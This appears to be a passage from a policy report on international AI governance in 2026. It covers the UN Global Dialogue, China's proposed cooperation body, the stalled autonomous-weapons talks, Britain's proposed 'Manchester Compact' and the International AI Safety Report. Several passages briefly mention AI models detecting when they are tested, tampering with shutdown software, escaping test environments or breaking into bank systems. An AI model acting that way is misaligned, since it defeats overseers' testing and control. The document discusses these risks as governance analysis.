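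The UN invited all 193 member states to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

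This ranking is closer to the plans of Brazil, India and Russia than the Bletchley Declaration is. It suggests that many governments choose development when they have to choose between concerns rather than add one more to a list.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) supplied evidence for the Dialogue in a preliminary report. Its 40 members include researchers from Japan, India and South Korea. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

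The panel explains the AI divide much as ABIN does, saying that poorer countries lack both access to AI and the ability to influence how it develops. The panel therefore covered inequality and control in the same report, which few of the six countries' planners have done. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The panel's mandate runs for three years, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

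China is building a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, where it presents itself as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. At a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, experts pointed out that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments. Some thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

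If the organisation grows, it could make an agreement on control easier or harder to reach. China could use it to bring warnings like TC260's to governments that currently care mostly about access. But the organisation and a rival American group could also both end up sharing technology among their members while requiring little of them on safety.

### Whether agreement requires shared priorities

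Sceptics argue that states won't accept costly limits to prevent a danger their planners do not rank. Optimists reply that governments need only overlapping interests to cooperate. A government worried about criminals and one worried about runaway AI could both benefit from reporting incidents, testing models and stopping hackers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both sides can be right. Suppose two countries would each lose $1 trillion if an AI system escaped control. Experts in country A put the chance of this at 4% a year, and those in country B at 0.5%. The governments are considering two measures. A strict limit on training the largest models would halve the risk but cost each country $10 billion a year. A shared system for reporting incidents would cut the risk by a twentieth but cost each $100 million.

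yearly benefit = chance × loss × share of the risk removed

| Measure | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | $20 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Incident reporting | $2 billion | $250 million | $100 million |

The sceptics are right that B rejects the limit, but B does accept incident reporting, as the optimists predict. Reporting still leaves 95% of the risk in place, so an agreement on it would be useful mainly if what governments learned from the reports changed B's estimate of the danger.

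A could also compensate B for supporting the limit. The limit brings A a net gain of $10 billion and B a net loss of $7.5 billion, so if A gave B something worth $8 billion, both would be better off. Real governments could offer computing power, access to models and training for researchers, which is roughly what many of them asked for at the UN. A country that cares mainly about development could then have good reason to support limits meant to prevent loss of control.

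Such a bargain requires trust that the benefits will continue, and episodes such as the Mythos suspension weaken that trust. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and minerals, want reassurance that they will keep access to the best American models.

The number of countries that must agree depends on the measure. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so they could do a great deal on their own to limit the training of very large models. The experts surveyed by Brandt and Segal considered a deal between the two countries the most likely route to a binding agreement, though Brandt and Segal call this a dim prospect. Such a deal would also leave out most of the world, so the priorities of Indian or Brazilian planners would hardly affect whether a limit existed,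 although their countries would have to live with the result.

Preventing misuse requires many governments to take part, because criminals can download an open model and run it almost anywhere. The optimists' case for coordination is strongest here, because misuse is also the danger that all six countries already mention, examine or prioritise in several documents.

China and the United States, though rivals, have already agreed on one narrow limit on AI. According to MIRI, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the American president, publicly agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. They could agree without sharing a view of AI in general because a launch that nobody ordered would hurt both countries. But they gave up little by agreeing, and the agreement did not limit either country's AI companies.

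### A test in Geneva: autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules.

More than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), an account of the Guardian's reporting. Brazil was one of seven countries that led the push for a treaty within a year. Delegates failed to overcome Russian objections and settled for a weaker mandate, under which countries will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)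 blames American as well as Russian opposition. Experts have two years to draft the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

Part of the problem is the convention's rule that all 128 parties must agree. Suppose each party had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently. The chance that all would accept it would be only 28%:

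0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

The calculation shows why a very popular proposal can still fail, although governments do not decide independently and the American and Russian objections were not random. The convention has produced no new law on weapons in the past 30 years.

The result seems to support the sceptics, since a large majority could not get a demanding limit past states that opposed it. But the priorities in foresight studies do not explain the votes well. ABIN mentions military AI only briefly, yet Brazil was among the strongest supporters of a treaty. What each country would have to give up explains the votes better, since a country with few autonomous weapons can more easily support a ban. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant states were those that have the technology, including the United States and Russia.

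The states' interests overlapped enough for even the reluctant ones to agree to draft a text, but not enough to produce a limit. This is only a modest success, because the reluctant states can block or weaken the text in two years' time.

Talks on autonomous weapons are also an imperfect guide to talks on loss of control. A state may gain from an autonomous weapon that harms its enemy, whereas a system that nobody can stop also threatens the country that built it. Governments should therefore find it easier to agree that they don't want such a system. They may still disagree over the steps that lead to it, because a model just short of that point could be very profitable or give its owner a military advantage.

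### A test to come: the Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, which includes all six countries, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that G20 members agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact's core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham fears that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

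Of the six governments, only China's has published something close to that fear. In September, TC260 warned of a "self-accelerating trend". The compact proposes four guardrails, and the other five countries could still support much of it for their own reasons.

| Proposed guardrail | Existing support in the six countries | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | TC260's principle on loss of control; human override in India's guidelines | "Control" can also mean political control or domestic ownership |
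| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | India's planned incident database; Korea AISI's proposal for shared reports | Governments may keep incidents secret for military or commercial reasons |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | ABIN's wish to audit foreign suppliers; spot checks by Chinese regulators | Governments may not trust one another's inspectors |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Concern about misuse in all six | Governments disagree about who the bad actors are |

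The BRICS statement on "ultimate authority and oversight" is so close to the first guardrail that Brazil, China, India and Russia could probably accept similar wording. They might interpret it differently, but negotiators could reduce the ambiguity by agreeing on a test, such as whether an AI agent stops when its operator tells it to and does not tamper with the shutdown software. A government could accept that test for its own models without ranking loss of control above jobs or dependence.

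Incident reporting depends on similar details. If one country counts only deaths and another counts every escape from a test environment, nobody can compare their totals. Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have worked together on a definition, and that the G7 is encouraging developers, through its reporting framework, to adopt the OECD's categories. South Korea, India and Brazil took part in this year's G7 summit as partners, so they have some experience of these discussions. Officials could start with incidents that worry every government, such as an AI agent breaking into a bank's computers, whether or not a criminal told it to.

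The United States may be the hardest member to persuade. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences. The American government might accept voluntary independent checks, but making them compulsory would contradict its present policy.

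Britain plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, describes consensus on such technical standards as Britain's first task. Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who used Britain's G20 presidency after the 2008 financial crisis to rally rich countries behind stronger financial regulation. But Brown was responding to a crisis that had already happened, and most of the experts surveyed by Brandt and Segal think a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change on AI.

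The same analysis lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies as obstacles. Britain has decided to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting to legislate may weaken its position, because other governments can ask why they should accept duties Britain has not yet placed on its own developers.

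The G20 has 21 members, far fewer than the group in Geneva. If each member again had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 21 would agree would be 81%. But the United States and Russia, whose objections prevented a stronger mandate on weapons, belong to both groups. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027, though Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Burnham's timetable could change dramatically.

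Sceptics would expect an agreement to repeat the principle of human control and leave everything else voluntary, while optimists would expect firm commitments on incidents and criminal misuse, even if the language on control stays vague. Reporting deadlines, common definitions and a list of accepted testers would be better signs of success than the number of signatures.

### Whether shared foresight could narrow the gap

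Governments might disagree less about how likely a danger is if their experts studied the same evidence. The most ambitious attempt at this so far is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. Brazil, China, India, Japan and South Korea nominated members of its advisory panel. Russia and the United States are not listed as nominating countries, although many researchers at American institutions helped write the report.

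People from the five countries contributed in other ways. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil's Federal University of Pernambuco were senior advisers. The Korean company Naver reviewed the report, and so did NASSCOM, the Indian trade association that helped write NITI Aayog's roadmap on jobs.

Bengio and colleagues devote about eight pages to loss of control and about five to the labour market. They define loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This definition is narrower and clearer than the everyday Chinese word for loss of control, so using it could help negotiators avoid talking about different things.

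The report by Bengio and colleagues concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for such a scenario but are improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. More models can also detect when people are testing them, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The report uses evidence from before December 2025, and some of the incidents have become more serious since. At the discussion in July 2026, one expert cited a breach of internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models.

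The report also covers some dangers that matter more to the six countries' planners. Its chapter on human autonomy includes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, a concern similar to the one in NISTEP's scenarios. The BRICS leaders also expressed concern about "excessive reliance" on AI in education. Japanese and Brazilian officials could therefore find a familiar concern in the report and read about loss of control alongside it.

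Ministers have taken up the report selectively. In one of its forewords, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian electronics minister, calls safety a critical priority and supports testing models for dangerous abilities. But he connects safety in India and other developing countries with inclusion and fair access to computing power, and does not mention loss of control. The British government planned to showcase the report at India's summit that same month, yet the declaration that 90 countries endorsed there left the subject out too. Sharing evidence was evidently not enough to get loss of control into the declaration.

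Members of the *International AI Safety Report* panel are supposed to share and promote its findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's membership list. The best example of how this can work is in South Korea, where KDI and Britain's AI Security Institute organised a presentation in Seoul on 15 May 2026, hosted by the British embassy. Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, described cyberattacks, malfunctions and labour-market disruption as growing risks.

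Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of Korea AISI, then announced a Korean edition that adds 26 domestic cases to the report's framework. According to KDI, the cases cover subjects such as technical safeguards, risk management, misuse and ways to reduce false answers. Local cases should make the report more useful to Korean companies and officials. They may also shift attention towards problems Korea has already experienced, since it has had no case of AI escaping human control.

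Foresight specialists also meet without AI safety institutes present. HSE University held its annual foresight conference in Moscow from 12 to 14 November 2025, where China's CASTED and Brazil's CGEE both presented their work. According to Yuan, 18 of the 46 abstracts on foresight mentioned AI. Those 18 were mainly about how AI could help with foresight, for example by building scenarios, and about the difficulties of using it.

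The conference shows that foresight methods spread easily between countries. Yuan credited Japan with pioneering large national Delphi surveys, and listed studies from Japan, South Korea, the United States, Germany and Britain as examples of how others analyse trends. One of these, *Global Trends 2040*, refers to "runaway AI", so CASTED knows of at least one foreign forecast that mentions the danger. But Yuan's own examples of AI research topics ranged from smart healthcare to satellite images, with ethics and applications in a single category. Neither Yuan nor CGEE discussed how to keep control of advanced AI systems, although their host's foresight study had included alignment.

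These exchanges have given specialists a common vocabulary. The experts at the July discussion saw growing agreement on which risks to study, partly because the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report cover similar ground. They noted that the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law, and Korea AISI uses the same ones. There is no sign that the exchanges have changed what national foresight bodies ask their experts. The specialists at the July discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before they had evidence of artificial general intelligence.

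It would be more useful for several foresight bodies to ask the same question. South Korea and Brazil have long-range studies under way, and Russia may soon update its AI strategy. Each could ask experts how likely it is that an AI system will operate outside anyone's control by 2035, and how much harm it would do. If the answers differed widely, the countries' specialists could compare their reasons. Similar answers would show governments that they disagreed about costs rather than the danger, and they could then bargain over who pays. Someone would also have to make sure that the negotiators saw the answers, which CGEE's experience with COP30 suggests can't be taken for granted.
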